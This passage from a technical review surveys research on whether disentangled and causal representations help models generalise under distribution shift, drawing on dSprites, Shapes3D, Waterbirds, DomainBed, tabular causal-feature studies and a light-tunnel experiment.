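Most experiments of this kind use dSprites, Shapes3D or MPI3D. The details below come from *Disentanglement in Difference* (2025) for dSprites and Shapes3D, and from *L-VAE* (2025) for one of several versions of MPI3D.

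| Dataset | Content | Factors (number of values) | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | White shapes on a black background | Shape (3), size (6), rotation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 |
| Shapes3D | An object in a coloured room | Floor colour (10), wall colour (10), object colour (10), size (8), shape (4), viewing angle (15) | 480,000 |
| MPI3D, complex version | Real objects on a robot arm | Object colour, shape and size, camera height, background colour, the arm's two axes of movement | 460,000 |

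dSprites contains each of its 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 combinations exactly once, and Shapes3D also contains each of its combinations once. All factors are therefore independent in the full datasets. Researchers create a shift by leaving some images out of training, for example all squares in the right half of the picture, or by sampling some combinations more often than others.

### Usefulness without a shift

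In the 2019 paper with the impossibility theorem, Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models without labels, using six variants of the VAE, six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds on each of seven datasets. The seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the network's starting weights. On average, the choice of variant explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and variant and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The remaining 41 per cent came from the seed. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels did not reliably identify the runs with high disentanglement scores.

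Newer methods may depend less on the random seed. *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning* (2026) learns codes without labels using a diffusion model, which turns noise into images step by step. The method's scores varied less between seeds than those of an earlier diffusion method, EncDiff, on Shapes3D and on a toy version of MPI3D. On Shapes3D it recovered all the factors, while EncDiff often confused floor colour, wall colour and object shape.

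The methods apply their penalties to the noisy, sampled codes, and Locatello and colleagues also found that stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of these codes less correlated. But a prediction head usually receives the means μᵢ, and for most of the methods these became more correlated as the penalty grew.

"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" tested whether disentanglement makes codes more useful by training simple classifiers to recover the true factors from each code. On the variants of dSprites, codes with higher disentanglement scores tended to give higher accuracy. The relation was weak or absent on some other datasets, such as Cars3D, which shows car models from different viewpoints. The paper also tested whether disentangled codes need fewer labels, using an efficiency score that divides a classifier's accuracy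 after 100 labelled examples by its accuracy after 10,000. More disentangled codes did not reliably score higher.

This ratio can miss a difference in accuracy. If one code gives 40 per cent accuracy with 100 labels and 80 per cent with 10,000, while another gives 30 and 60 per cent, both score 0.5, even though the first is more accurate in both cases. Locatello and colleagues also warn that their models did not reliably produce disentangled codes, so the result might change with better models.

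A harder task produced a more positive result. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?*, van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2019) used modified dSprites and Shapes3D images to make puzzles like those in some intelligence tests. Each puzzle is a three-by-three grid of pictures with the last one missing. Between one and three factors, such as the object's colour, stay the same along each row, and the model has to choose the missing picture from six candidates. The researchers trained 360 encoders without labels, then trained 3,600 networks to solve the puzzles from the encoders' frozen codes.

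During the first 20,000 training steps, the networks with more disentangled codes were more accurate. Accuracy correlated strongly with two measures of disentanglement, the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores, and slightly less with a third, the DCI score. The encoder's reconstruction error, which reflects how much information the code contains, was a much poorer predictor at this stage. The arrangement of the information therefore seems to have mattered as well as the amount. After 100,000 steps, the correlation with disentanglement was no longer strong, and reconstruction error had become the better predictor. The benefit was therefore limited to learning from relatively few examples. Each step used 32 new puzzles, so 20,000 steps amount to 640,000 puzzles.

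In their 2020 paper, Locatello and colleagues repeated the Shapes3D puzzles with encoders trained on pairs of images. Encoders with a lower reconstruction loss gave higher accuracy, but again only when there were few examples. In both experiments, the test puzzles came from the same distribution as the training puzzles. The results therefore support part of the weak claim, that disentangled codes make a new task easier to learn, but neither experiment tests robustness.

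### Correlated factors

Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models to find out what happens when two factors are correlated in the training data. They also proved that this correlation can make entangled codes score better than disentangled ones on the usual training objective.

The prior of a standard VAE makes the coordinates of the code independent, p(z) = p(z₁) ⋯ p(zₙ). Suppose the true factors are dependent, and some smooth, invertible map turns their distribution into this prior. Then, by the proposition, the model can match the true distribution of images only if its code is entangled. In a disentangled code each factor depends on one coordinate, so independent coordinates imply independent factors. If height and foot size are correlated, for example, a model with a disentangled code would generate too many tall people with small feet.

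For example, let size c₁ and viewing angle c₂ be standard normal variables with a correlation of 0.8. The entangled code

z₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/√3.6, z₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/√0.4

consists of two independent standard normals, so a model with this code can fit the data perfectly. A disentangled model cannot. The proof shows that the divergence between the true and modelled distributions of images equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of factors:

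D_KL(p\*(x) ‖ p_θ(x)) = D_KL(p\*(c) ‖ p_θ(c)).

If the code is disentangled, p_θ(c) must be a product of distributions, one for each factor. The smallest possible divergence is then the mutual information between the factors, which is −½ ln(1 − ρ²) for two normal variables with correlation ρ. This is 0.51 nats per image when ρ = 0.8 but only 0.05 nats when ρ = 0.3, so entangling the code reduces the divergence very little when the correlation is weak.

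The proposition describes the best possible fit. Methods such as the β-VAE add penalties meant to encourage disentanglement, and these might outweigh the pressure to entangle. Träuble and colleagues therefore trained six methods, each with six penalty strengths and five seeds, on datasets where they had made one pair of factors correlated. They sampled each combination with probability proportional to

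exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / (2σ²)),

where α puts the two factors on the same scale. A small σ keeps the combinations close to a line, so it means a strong correlation.

The entanglement score for a pair of factors is based on the importance of each coordinate for each factor, as in the DCI score. Every coordinate is linked to every factor, with the importance as the strength of the link, and all links weaker than some threshold are removed. The pair's score is the highest threshold at which a chain of links still connects the two factors. The averages over 180 models were as follows.

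| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Median of other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: size and viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.08–0.09 |
| dSprites: rotation and horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| MPI3D: the arm's two axes | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15–0.16 |

Entanglement rose with correlation in all three datasets, but much more in Shapes3D than in the others. Two other Shapes3D pairs, object colour and size (0.29) and object colour and viewing angle (0.25), also had high scores at σ = 0.2. In Shapes3D models trained on strongly correlated data, the codes typically resembled the formula above, with one coordinate following the line of correlation and another capturing deviations from it.

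The usual disentanglement metrics did not reveal this entanglement. Their scores had no clear trend as the correlation became stronger, partly because they average over all the factors. Even when Träuble and colleagues computed them for the correlated pair alone, only the DCI score clearly revealed the problem. A good overall score is therefore weak evidence that a model has disentangled the factors whose correlation may change after a shift.

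### Repairing or preventing the entanglement

Träuble and colleagues then tried to repair the codes with a few labels. They used the labelled images to find the two coordinates that mattered most for the correlated factors, fitted a linear regression from these coordinates to the factors, and replaced the coordinates with the regression's predictions. For size and viewing angle at σ = 0.2, 100 labels reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels reduced it only to 0.15.

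The linear repair can fail if the mixture involves more than two coordinates, or if a factor has no natural order, such as colour. A small neural network with 1,000 labels reduced the score for object colour and size from 0.30 to 0.16. But the labels came from images in which the factors were independent, which someone working with collected data may not have.

This is evidence for the weak claim, but it is unexpected because the code that proved easy to repair was entangled. The repair was easy because the code mixed the two factors almost linearly and kept them separate from the others, which is roughly what we would expect from the earlier results about recovering blocks of factors.

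Training on pairs of images that differed in one factor prevented most of the entanglement from the start. The pairs preserved the correlation, so when size changed, for example, its new value still had to fit the viewing angle and was usually very close to the old one. Even so, the 360 models trained this way were much better disentangled, and many had a perfect DCI score under the strongest correlation. This result is stronger than the theorem about natural pairs guarantees. Another 1,020 models, trained on pairs that simulated interventions on the factors, did similarly well.

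Another option is to change the prior. *FlexCausal* (Jin, Tao and Zhai, 2026) lets parts of the code depend on one another according to a causal graph, and assumes independence only for the noise in each part. This removes the conflict in the proposition, but the method needs labels and a graph specified in advance. It also assumes there are no hidden common causes, so it would not cover foot length and body height unless the graph included age and sex.

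### What an entangled model can still do

The entangled models generalized surprisingly well to some unseen combinations of factors. Träuble and colleagues examined the Shapes3D model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2, which disentangled the other factors but mixed size and viewing angle. The model reconstructed images with six combinations of size and angle that had zero probability in training. In a plot of the two mixed coordinates, the training images formed a slanted grid, and the new images extended it in the right directions. Four other models showed similar patterns.

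An entangled code can therefore represent new combinations in an orderly way, which counts against the view that only disentangled codes can. But Träuble and colleagues checked this only qualitatively, by looking at reconstructions and plots from a few models they had selected for high DCI scores. They did not test whether a prediction head would stay accurate.

Other models have failed similar checks. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) tested models on Shapes3D images with combinations of object colour and shape missing from training. The baseline models mostly reproduced the colour correctly but often drew the shape that had appeared with that colour in training. If a colour always comes with one shape, a model can reconstruct the training images without encoding shape separately, which may be why it fails on new combinations.

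### New colours and a real robot

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, measured how prediction heads perform after a shift. They rendered a million images of a robot finger and a cube. The images vary in seven factors: the finger's three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. The images are larger than those in most earlier datasets, and the finger can hide part of the cube. Some factors are correlated because the finger cannot pass through the cube or the floor. They also labelled 1,809 photographs of the real robot.

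One study trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half of them on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Only models trained on pairs fully disentangled the factors, and 29 per cent of the models trained on pairs had DCI scores above 0.99. The study then froze each encoder, trained heads to predict every factor except colour, and tested the heads on unfamiliar data.

| What changes at test time | Familiar to the encoder? | Relation between disentanglement and accuracy |
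|---|---|---|
| Cube colours that the head has not seen | Yes | Strong for boosted trees, mild for neural networks |
| Cube colours that neither encoder nor head has seen | No | Weaker, but still noticeable for boosted trees |
| Photographs of the real robot | No | Minor at best |

Boosted trees combine many small decision trees that each split the data on one coordinate at a time. Dittadi and colleagues argue that this makes them depend on coordinates that align well with the factors, whereas a neural network can learn to undo the mixing with enough data.

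Disentangling the code helps with new colours but did not change any prediction in the hospital example, because both features varied in training there and the data determined both weights. Suppose p is the cube's position, h is its hue, and the entangled code is (p + h, h). If a head is trained only on cubes with h = 0.2, the second coordinate never changes. The head can fit the training data without it, by predicting the position as the first coordinate minus 0.2. For a cube with h = 0.7, this prediction is too high by 0.5. If the code is (p, h), a head that uses only the first coordinate gives the right position for every hue.

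Disentanglement can therefore help when a nuisance factor does not vary in the head's training data, because the head cannot learn to correct for it from those data. This case is important but differs from spurious correlation. In these experiments, cube colour carried no useful information about the joint angles or the cube's position, so relying on it would not have improved the heads' predictions during training.

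Codes with high DCI scores gave more accurate predictions even without a shift, so some of the benefit may simply have come from the codes containing more usable information.

Disentanglement made little difference on the photographs, but adding noise to the training images helped significantly. The noise had no effect when the encoder had already been trained on the colours. With noise, the heads located the cube in the real photographs with an average error below 5 per cent along each axis, although the encoder had been trained only on simulated images. For the shift from simulation to reality, this simple way of making the encoder less sensitive to small changes seems to have been more useful than disentangling the factors.

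Encoders sometimes remain useful on very different images. *Transferring disentangled representations* (2024) found that an encoder trained on coloured dSprites images could be used to recognise floor and wall colours in Shapes3D without further training, even from a single coordinate. However, these colours dominate the images. In another transfer, where colour was a new factor, classifiers recognised it less well. Further training of the encoder helped, but less so when the classifier could use only one coordinate, which suggests that colour was encoded across several coordinates.

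### From predicting factors to controlling the robot

Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, tested control instead of prediction. (OOD stands for out-of-distribution and RL for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards.) They trained 240 encoders on the robot images, half with pairs and half without. On the frozen codes, they trained 11,520 control policies to reach for the cube or push it to a target. Policy training used four cube colours.

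The tests covered colours that were new to the agent but in the encoder's training data, colours that were new to both, a sphere in place of the cube, and the real robot. Many agents were robust to these changes, and some worked on the real robot without further training.

They recommend choosing an encoder by how accurately a small network can predict the factors from its code after a comparable shift, rather than by its disentanglement score. This accuracy reliably predicted how well the agents generalised across many of the shifts. Learning to predict the factors also takes about a thousand times less computation than learning to reach for the cube. But it requires labelled images from the shifted setting or a good substitute for that setting, which may be hard to get for a shift that nobody anticipated.

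### Unseen combinations

Montero and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, left some combinations of factors out of training and tested whether VAEs could reconstruct them. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (2024) reuses one of their tests, in which the training set has no squares in the right half of the picture but does have squares on the left and other shapes on the right. If a model had learned shape and position as separate factors, one might expect it to reconstruct squares on the right.

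The models generally failed at the harder combinations, and the more disentangled models did no better. Montero and colleagues got the same outcome when they gave the decoder a perfectly disentangled code instead of one from a trained encoder. This is strong evidence that a disentangled code is not enough for generating new combinations, because they set the degree of disentanglement directly instead of comparing models that happened to differ in it.

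Poor reconstruction is weaker evidence about prediction, which does not require a decoder. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) argues that poor reconstruction may be caused by the decoder, and that pixel differences are a poor measure of image quality. The paper instead tested how well unseen combinations of factors could be classified from the encoder's code, and found that more disentangled codes generalised better.

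Montero and colleagues examined the encoders in a 2022 paper, *Lost in Latent Space*. They found that when a model failed, its encoder had also put the unseen combinations in the wrong region of the code. Models succeeded when training left out too few examples to be a hard test, or when the excluded factors affected separate parts of the image. The second condition might partly explain Träuble and colleagues' reconstructions, since the viewing angle changes the whole room while size changes only the object. In contrast, a square's shape and position affect the same pixels.

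Removing combinations of factors from the training data also creates a spurious feature. If no square appears on the right, a classifier can learn that any object on the right is not a square. The tests are therefore relevant to robustness even for people who don't want to generate images.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) measures the resulting loss of accuracy in ordinary image networks. Most of them had perfect accuracy on familiar combinations of factors in I-RAVEN, a dataset based on visual reasoning puzzles, but none scored above 70 per cent on unseen combinations. Two newer designs, ConvNeXt and the Swin Transformer, reached at most 68.8 and 62.1 per cent. A network whose architecture keeps the factors separate, both when it computes its output and when training updates its weights, scored 100 per cent on both familiar and unseen combinations.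 It was also nearly perfect on unseen combinations in Shapes3D, and the results for MPI3D were broadly similar.

This result revises the pessimistic conclusion from 2021. Networks can generalise to new combinations of factors if their separation is built into the whole network, not just encouraged in one layer of a VAE. But the comparison does not isolate the benefit of a disentangled code, because the networks differ in their overall architecture.

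### Values outside the training range

Schott and colleagues (2022), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, also tested values that were missing from training. These values lay between the training values in the interpolation tests and outside their range in the extrapolation tests, for instance large objects after training on small and medium ones. The study covered 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models on dSprites, Shapes3D, MPI3D and a set of generated faces. The models learned without labels, with weak supervision or with full labels.

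All the approaches had trouble inferring the true factors under these shifts, and performance dropped further on the more realistic datasets. More supervision did not solve the problem. These results are consistent with the identifiability theorems, whose guarantees are limited outside the training range.

But when only one factor was outside its training range, the errors were mostly confined to that factor, and the models still predicted the others fairly accurately. This may be enough for a robot that has to grasp objects in unusually bright light, because it needs to know their shape and size but not the brightness. It is unclear how much disentanglement contributed to this, because models trained in very different ways showed the same pattern.

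### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is about where the shift takes effect. A disentanglement score describes the code only for the kind of images used to compute it. Well-separated coordinates can help if the encoder handles the new images correctly and the difficulty is training a head on limited data, but a good score on familiar data is little assurance of this benefit if the encoder itself fails on the new images. This would explain why Dittadi and colleagues found a clear benefit for colours the encoder had been trained on and almost none for real photographs.

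Supervision also matters. Locatello and colleagues had few reliably disentangled codes to compare in 2019, so they could have missed a benefit that appears only at high levels of disentanglement. Dittadi and colleagues had many such codes, but got them by training on pairs of images. Pairs also give the encoder extra information about what can change between images, which might improve generalisation in ways a disentanglement score does not measure.

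Most of these studies train many models and check whether the more disentangled ones do better, but the models may also differ in other ways, especially in how much information they keep. A cleaner test would take a single disentangled representation, mix its coordinates with a known rotation, and train the same kind of head on the original and mixed versions. Both versions would contain the same information, so any difference in accuracy after a shift would come from how that information is arranged. To test the strong claim, the head's training data would also need a spurious correlation that later changes, as in Funke and colleagues' experiments with digits and faces.

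## Benchmarks with natural images, tables and physical systems

Nobody has a complete list of the factors behind a photograph of a bird or a patient's medical record, so researchers usually cannot compute a disentanglement score for representations learned from such data. They can still measure how much accuracy a model loses after a shift. Benchmarks with natural data therefore test the robustness argument indirectly, by comparing methods inspired by disentanglement or causality with ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which minimises the average error over all training examples.

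### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds in 2020. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water or land. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird, and the background is a spurious feature.

| Bird | Background | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | Land | 3,498 |
| Landbird | Water | 184 |
| Waterbird | Water | 1,057 |
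| Waterbird | Land | 56 |

A model that looked only at the background would be right for 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95 per cent, but wrong for every waterbird on land. Average accuracy hides this failure because those birds make up only 1.2 per cent of the images. Worst-group accuracy reveals it. One computes the accuracy separately for each group g and takes the lowest:

min over g of P(f(X) = Y | G = g).

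The background-only model has a worst-group accuracy of 0. If a shift changes only how common the four groups are, accuracy after the shift cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy, because it is a weighted average of the four group accuracies.

In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) compared 22 training methods on Waterbirds and similar datasets. LISA, which trains on blends of images, did best on Waterbirds, with a worst-group accuracy of 87.0 per cent. They chose each method's settings by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires background labels for that data.

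### Training on some domains and testing on another

The PACS dataset contains images of seven categories, such as dogs and guitars, in each of four styles, or domains, from photographs to sketches. Researchers train a model on three domains, test it on the fourth, and repeat this with each domain as the test domain.

This poses a different problem from Waterbirds. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) notes that domain-specific features do not correlate with the classes in standard benchmarks of this type. A model that relies on colour may do badly on sketches because they have none, but it has not learned to associate a drawing style with dogs.

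In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a suite of seven datasets, including PACS, for comparing specialised methods with ordinary training under equal conditions. They found that no method did significantly better than carefully tuned ordinary training, even though many papers had reported improvements.

They also showed that a comparison means little unless researchers report how they chose among their trained models. Researchers can use held-out data from the training domains, or leave out each training domain in turn and pick the settings that work best on the omitted domains. They can also use data from the test domain, but this gives optimistic results because nobody would have such data for an unforeseen shift.

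A later table in *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) shows that the differences between methods can be small. The four domains are art, clip art, product pictures and ordinary photographs. Ordinary training averaged 60.6 per cent accuracy. SagNet, which tries to reduce reliance on style, averaged 62.5 per cent, and CORAL, which aligns the statistics of the codes from different domains, averaged 62.4 per cent. Invariant risk minimisation averaged 58.0 per cent and was below ordinary training on all four domains.

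Specialised methods can help more when a strong spurious correlation reverses. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial spurious features to medical data. The specialised methods clearly beat ordinary training only when the correlation was so extreme that ordinary training did worse than chance after the reversal. Even then, they performed far worse than a model trained on data without the spurious feature.

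Most of these methods try to make a code invariant or to balance errors between domains. Their modest results are evidence against particular ways of using several domains, but they provide little evidence about codes that keep every factor in its own coordinate.

### Which methods help under which shift

In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues (2022) trained more than 85,000 models on six datasets using 19 methods, including one meant to learn disentangled representations. Four of the datasets, including dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, have controlled factors. The other two contain tissue images from several hospitals (Camelyon17) and pictures from wildlife cameras (iWildCam).

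For each dataset, Wiles and colleagues chose one attribute as the label and another as a nuisance, such as the hospital. They created three shifts by controlling which combinations of the two appeared in training. In the main test sets, all combinations were equally common.

| Shift | Training data | Most consistent methods |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Label and nuisance correlate, with a few uncorrelated examples | Learned augmentation with CycleGAN |
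| Low-data drift | Some nuisance values are rare | Pretraining on ImageNet |
| Unseen data | Some nuisance values are missing | Pretraining and standard augmentations |

Pretraining means first training the network on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CycleGAN learns to change an image's nuisance attribute while leaving the rest alone, such as turning a red heart into a blue one. In the hospital example, it would produce copies of each X-ray with the marks of the other scanner, so that the scanner no longer predicted the diagnosis. This may explain why CycleGAN helps most against spurious correlations, but it requires labels for the nuisance attribute.

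Wiles and colleagues conclude that disentangling, which they tested with a β-VAE, brought limited improvements at best. Specialised methods for several domains were rarely much better than simple augmentations. Random colour changes, one such augmentation, were essential on Shapes3D and MPI3D but reduced accuracy on the tissue images, where colour presumably carries useful information. No method was best everywhere, and pretraining did not always help on the two real-world datasets.

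Wiles and colleagues chose models using validation data that usually matched the test distribution, which gave every method an advantage without favouring any particular one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also reported results under such a rule, so it cannot fully explain the greater optimism of Wiles and colleagues, who also tested pretraining and a wider range of augmentations. These produced many of the gains.

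The result is weaker evidence about disentanglement than it looks, because a β-VAE trained without extra supervision often fails to disentangle the factors, as Locatello and colleagues had shown. Its poor performance is a good reason to expect little from a β-VAE in practice, but it does not show how a truly disentangled code would perform.

Recent papers that report success are also hard to interpret, because they often change several things at once. In *CGRL*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation network, and report better accuracy than strong baselines under several types of shift. They argue that robust classification requires disentangling the part of a node's code that is typical of its class from interference by other classes. Their method combines a module that reweights parts of the code with four training objectives: pulling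 members of a class together, pushing classes apart, reconstructing the graph and predicting the labels.

Any of these could improve accuracy. An ablation, which removes one component at a time, would isolate the effect of disentanglement only if the other components remained equally effective. Removing the objective that pushes classes apart would not isolate it, because that objective also directly makes classification easier. Separating class structure from interference is also a looser aim than giving each factor its own coordinate, so even an ablation that isolated the effect would test a different claim.

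### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested a much simpler remedy. They trained a network in the ordinary way on data with a spurious correlation, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer (the linear prediction head) on a small dataset with equal numbers of examples from each group. On Waterbirds and CelebA, this did about as well as specialised methods that train the whole network with group labels.

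In the hospital example, if someone retrains the head on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients from each scanner, the scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis, so the new head uses only the shadow. This has the same effect as deleting the scanner's weight by hand, but nobody has to know which coordinate encodes the scanner, and it works equally well on an entangled code.

A linear head can use only what is already in the code. If retraining the head raises worst-group accuracy, the frozen code must have contained the core feature in a form that a weighted sum could recover, and the original head must have given that feature too little weight. This suggests that networks trained in the ordinary way on such data often encode the shape of the bird as well as the background, and that much of the error on the worst group comes from the head.

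This is a problem for the strong claim, because disentangling the code would not fix the head. It also weakens one reason for the weak claim, because the head can be fixed without a disentangled code. A disentangled code would still have an advantage if there were no balanced data, because deleting a weight doesn't require any.

Last-layer retraining also has limits. The networks in the main image experiments had been pretrained on ImageNet, so they had learned to recognise many objects before they saw the spurious correlation. The method also requires enough examples from the rare groups, and it does not remedy every shift. When Bell and colleagues reanalysed earlier published results, it was the best method on Waterbirds but the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of images of objects in varied surroundings. In their own tests it was the best on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 87.8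 per cent.

### Do the benchmarks measure reliance on spurious features?

Such disagreements led Bell and colleagues to ask which benchmarks are valid. They argue that a valid benchmark should distinguish between methods, rank them much as similar benchmarks do, and include some groups on which ordinary training does much worse than on others.

To decide which benchmarks are similar, they measure how much of the difficulty comes from the spurious correlation:

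K = log [P(labels of the worst group | reweighted model) / P(labels of the worst group | ordinary model)].

The reweighted model is the same network trained with more weight on examples from small groups. K is high if this makes the model assign much higher probability to the correct labels in the worst group. Waterbirds has a K of 1.32 and CelebA 2.39, while NICO++ has −0.47, so reweighting does not help there. The best method on NICO++ had a worst-group accuracy of only 37.8 per cent, but spurious correlations do not seem to be the main reason. ImageNetBG, which varies the backgrounds of ImageNet pictures, failed all three tests.

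Bell and colleagues suggest that practitioners use the method that did best on the benchmark whose K is closest to that of their own data. This gave the best result on five of eight test datasets, including one tie. On MetaShift, however, it chose a method that scored 72.3 per cent, while the method with the best average over the valid benchmarks scored 80.0. K is therefore more useful for explaining why benchmarks disagree than for choosing a method.

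*Spawrious* (2023) observes that all the DomainBed datasets except the coloured digits focus on new domains instead of spurious correlations. Waterbirds and CelebA contain spurious correlations, but their test images do not come from an unseen domain. Good results on either type of benchmark may therefore not carry over to the other.

Results on the coloured digits also depend heavily on the choice of training domains. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022), colour predicts the label in most domains, but the relation is reversed in one. Baseline methods did badly in that domain even when a further domain with the usual relation was available. When the researchers instead added a domain with a similar reversal, the worst accuracy came much closer to the median. So a method can look robust because one of its training domains resembles the hardest test domain.

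Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) extend this criticism in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* On many popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate on familiar data are also more accurate after the shift, a pattern called accuracy on the line. The paper argues that most leading datasets do not contain shifts that would reveal reliance on spurious features, whereas many had taken the pattern to mean that such features do little harm in practice.

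In the hospital example, the original head, which always follows the scanner, is more accurate than the repaired one at the first hospital and after any shift too mild to justify the repair. After such a mild shift, the two heads are on the line, even though the original relies completely on a spurious feature. Only a larger shift would reverse their order and reveal that reliance.

Averaging can hide the same problem within a single test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched test sets for groups of examples on which models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse. They report finding such groups in widely used benchmarks, some containing over half of the test examples. A search like this can be expected to find some of these groups by chance, so their existence alone is weak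 evidence. But chance is a less likely explanation here because some of the groups are large and their examples have recognisable content in common.

This criticism weakens DomainBed's negative results for causal methods, because ordinary training can score best on a test that does not penalise spurious features without being robust to them. But the test's flaws are not evidence that causal methods work, so their defenders still need benchmarks where the relevant correlations change and causal methods do better.

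### Causal features in tables

Tables allow a more direct test of whether core features are enough for good predictions, because each column already holds a named variable. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and voting. For each task, they used existing research to select the columns that almost certainly affect the label. They also selected a larger set of "arguably causal" columns, for which the effect was plausible or might run in both directions.

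The diabetes task had 25 features and used racial groups as domains. Nastl and Hardt counted four features as causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 as arguably causal, including obesity and diet. They classified high blood pressure as anti-causal because diabetes increases the risk of it.

The main comparison involved training 42,000 models and selecting among them by accuracy on validation data from the training domains. In all 16 tasks, models with all the features had the highest accuracy, within statistical error, in both the training and the test domains. In seven tasks, models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

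Lower accuracy might be an acceptable price for stability, so they also compared the shift gap,

Δ = accuracy in the test domain − accuracy in the training domains.

The gap is usually negative, and values closer to zero are better. In seven tasks, models using all the features had a significantly better gap than models using only the causal features. The causal features had the better gap in only one task, hospital mortality, where the model achieved it by always predicting the more common label, which can be very stable without being useful.

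In the eight tasks with suitable data, no specialised causal method improved on standard models trained on the arguably causal features. In all five tasks with anti-causal features, adding them to the causal features improved accuracy in the test domain.

Nastl and Hardt tested whether they had chosen the wrong features by removing one causal feature at a time, adding one feature at a time to the larger selection, and trying 500 random subsets per task. Almost none of these selections beat the full set. The exception was in predicting whether a student answers a question correctly, where removing the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy in the new domain. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so the exception does not support the causal argument.

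Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the features still violated the theory's assumptions. In three datasets where the causal models did especially badly, the relation between many supposedly causal features and the label changed strongly between domains, while many non-causal features had a stable relation to the label. In the income data, for example, place of birth and race were among the supposedly causal features whose relation to the label changed. Either these features are not causes, or unmeasured variables affect both them and the label.

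They also made artificial data in which causal features win:

y = ax + s(b · r) + noise.

Here x is the cause, r contains the non-causal features, and s is 1 in training. The full model, which uses all the features, predicted better when s stayed at 1 in the test data. The causal model, which uses only x, predicted better when s became −1. If x and r are independent and the noise and b · r each have mean 0 and variance 1, then with enough data the mean squared error is 1 + s² for the causal model and 1 + (1 − s)² for the full model. The causal model therefore has the lower error only when s is below one half, which means the non-causal relation has lost more than half its strength.

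Machlanski and colleagues' explanation is convincing for these datasets and largely compatible with Nastl and Hardt's own. Both groups accept that, in theory, causal features protect against large shifts. Nastl and Hardt conclude that the assumptions behind this rarely hold in common tables, and Machlanski and colleagues give reasons why. Deciding afterwards that no unstable feature was really causal would be a weaker defence, because it would make the claim that causal features are stable true by definition and no help in choosing features for a new domain.

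Nastl and Hardt also note that the best predictor may be the same in every domain. This happens, for example, if domains differ only in how common each combination of features is. Using all the available features then carries little risk. They acknowledge that images may be different, and mention promising results for causal methods on wildlife pictures and on a version of PACS with spurious correlations.

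### A physical test of causal representation learning

In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested whether a learner can find causal variables in raw data, which Nastl and Hardt did not test. They used a light tunnel, a small laboratory device in which light passes through two rotating polarising filters to a camera. The researchers control five factors: the brightness of the red, green and blue light (R, G and B) and the angles of the two filters (θ₁ and θ₂). A method has to recover these settings from the images or sensor readings.

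The physics is simple. The brightness of the picture is roughly linear in R, G and B until the camera overexposes, and the filters multiply it by a factor proportional to

cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀,

where β₀ is a small positive constant for the light that leaks through. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections around the edge of the image reveal each one. A supervised network could reliably recover all five factors from the images, so the information was there.

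Gamella and colleagues tried one method from each of three families. The first, contrastive causal representation learning, uses data from different interventions. They trained it on 60,000 images, 10,000 from each environment. On real images, its recovered factors had a mean correlation of only 0.29 with the true ones, where 1 would be perfect. The correlation rose to 0.89 when they replaced the real images with noise-free simulations with the same settings. The method evidently depends on a noise-free relation between factors and images, which its implementation assumes.

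The second method compares several views of the same scene, such as a photograph and a sensor reading, to find the factors they share. It recovered the three colours fairly well but failed on the filter angles, even though one of the views was an almost exact reading of the angle. The sensor encoder worked, but the image encoder did not find the angle, although a supervised network with the same architecture could.

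CITRIS, the third method, learns from sequences and uses labels for which factor an intervention changed at each step. On average, its coordinates explained 9 per cent of the variance of the factors they were meant to encode. With simulated data the figure was only 12 per cent, so noise cannot be the main cause of the failure. Gamella and colleagues could not rule out a poor choice of network or too little data. They also left out a step that helps select good models in the original CITRIS work, because it requires the true factors.

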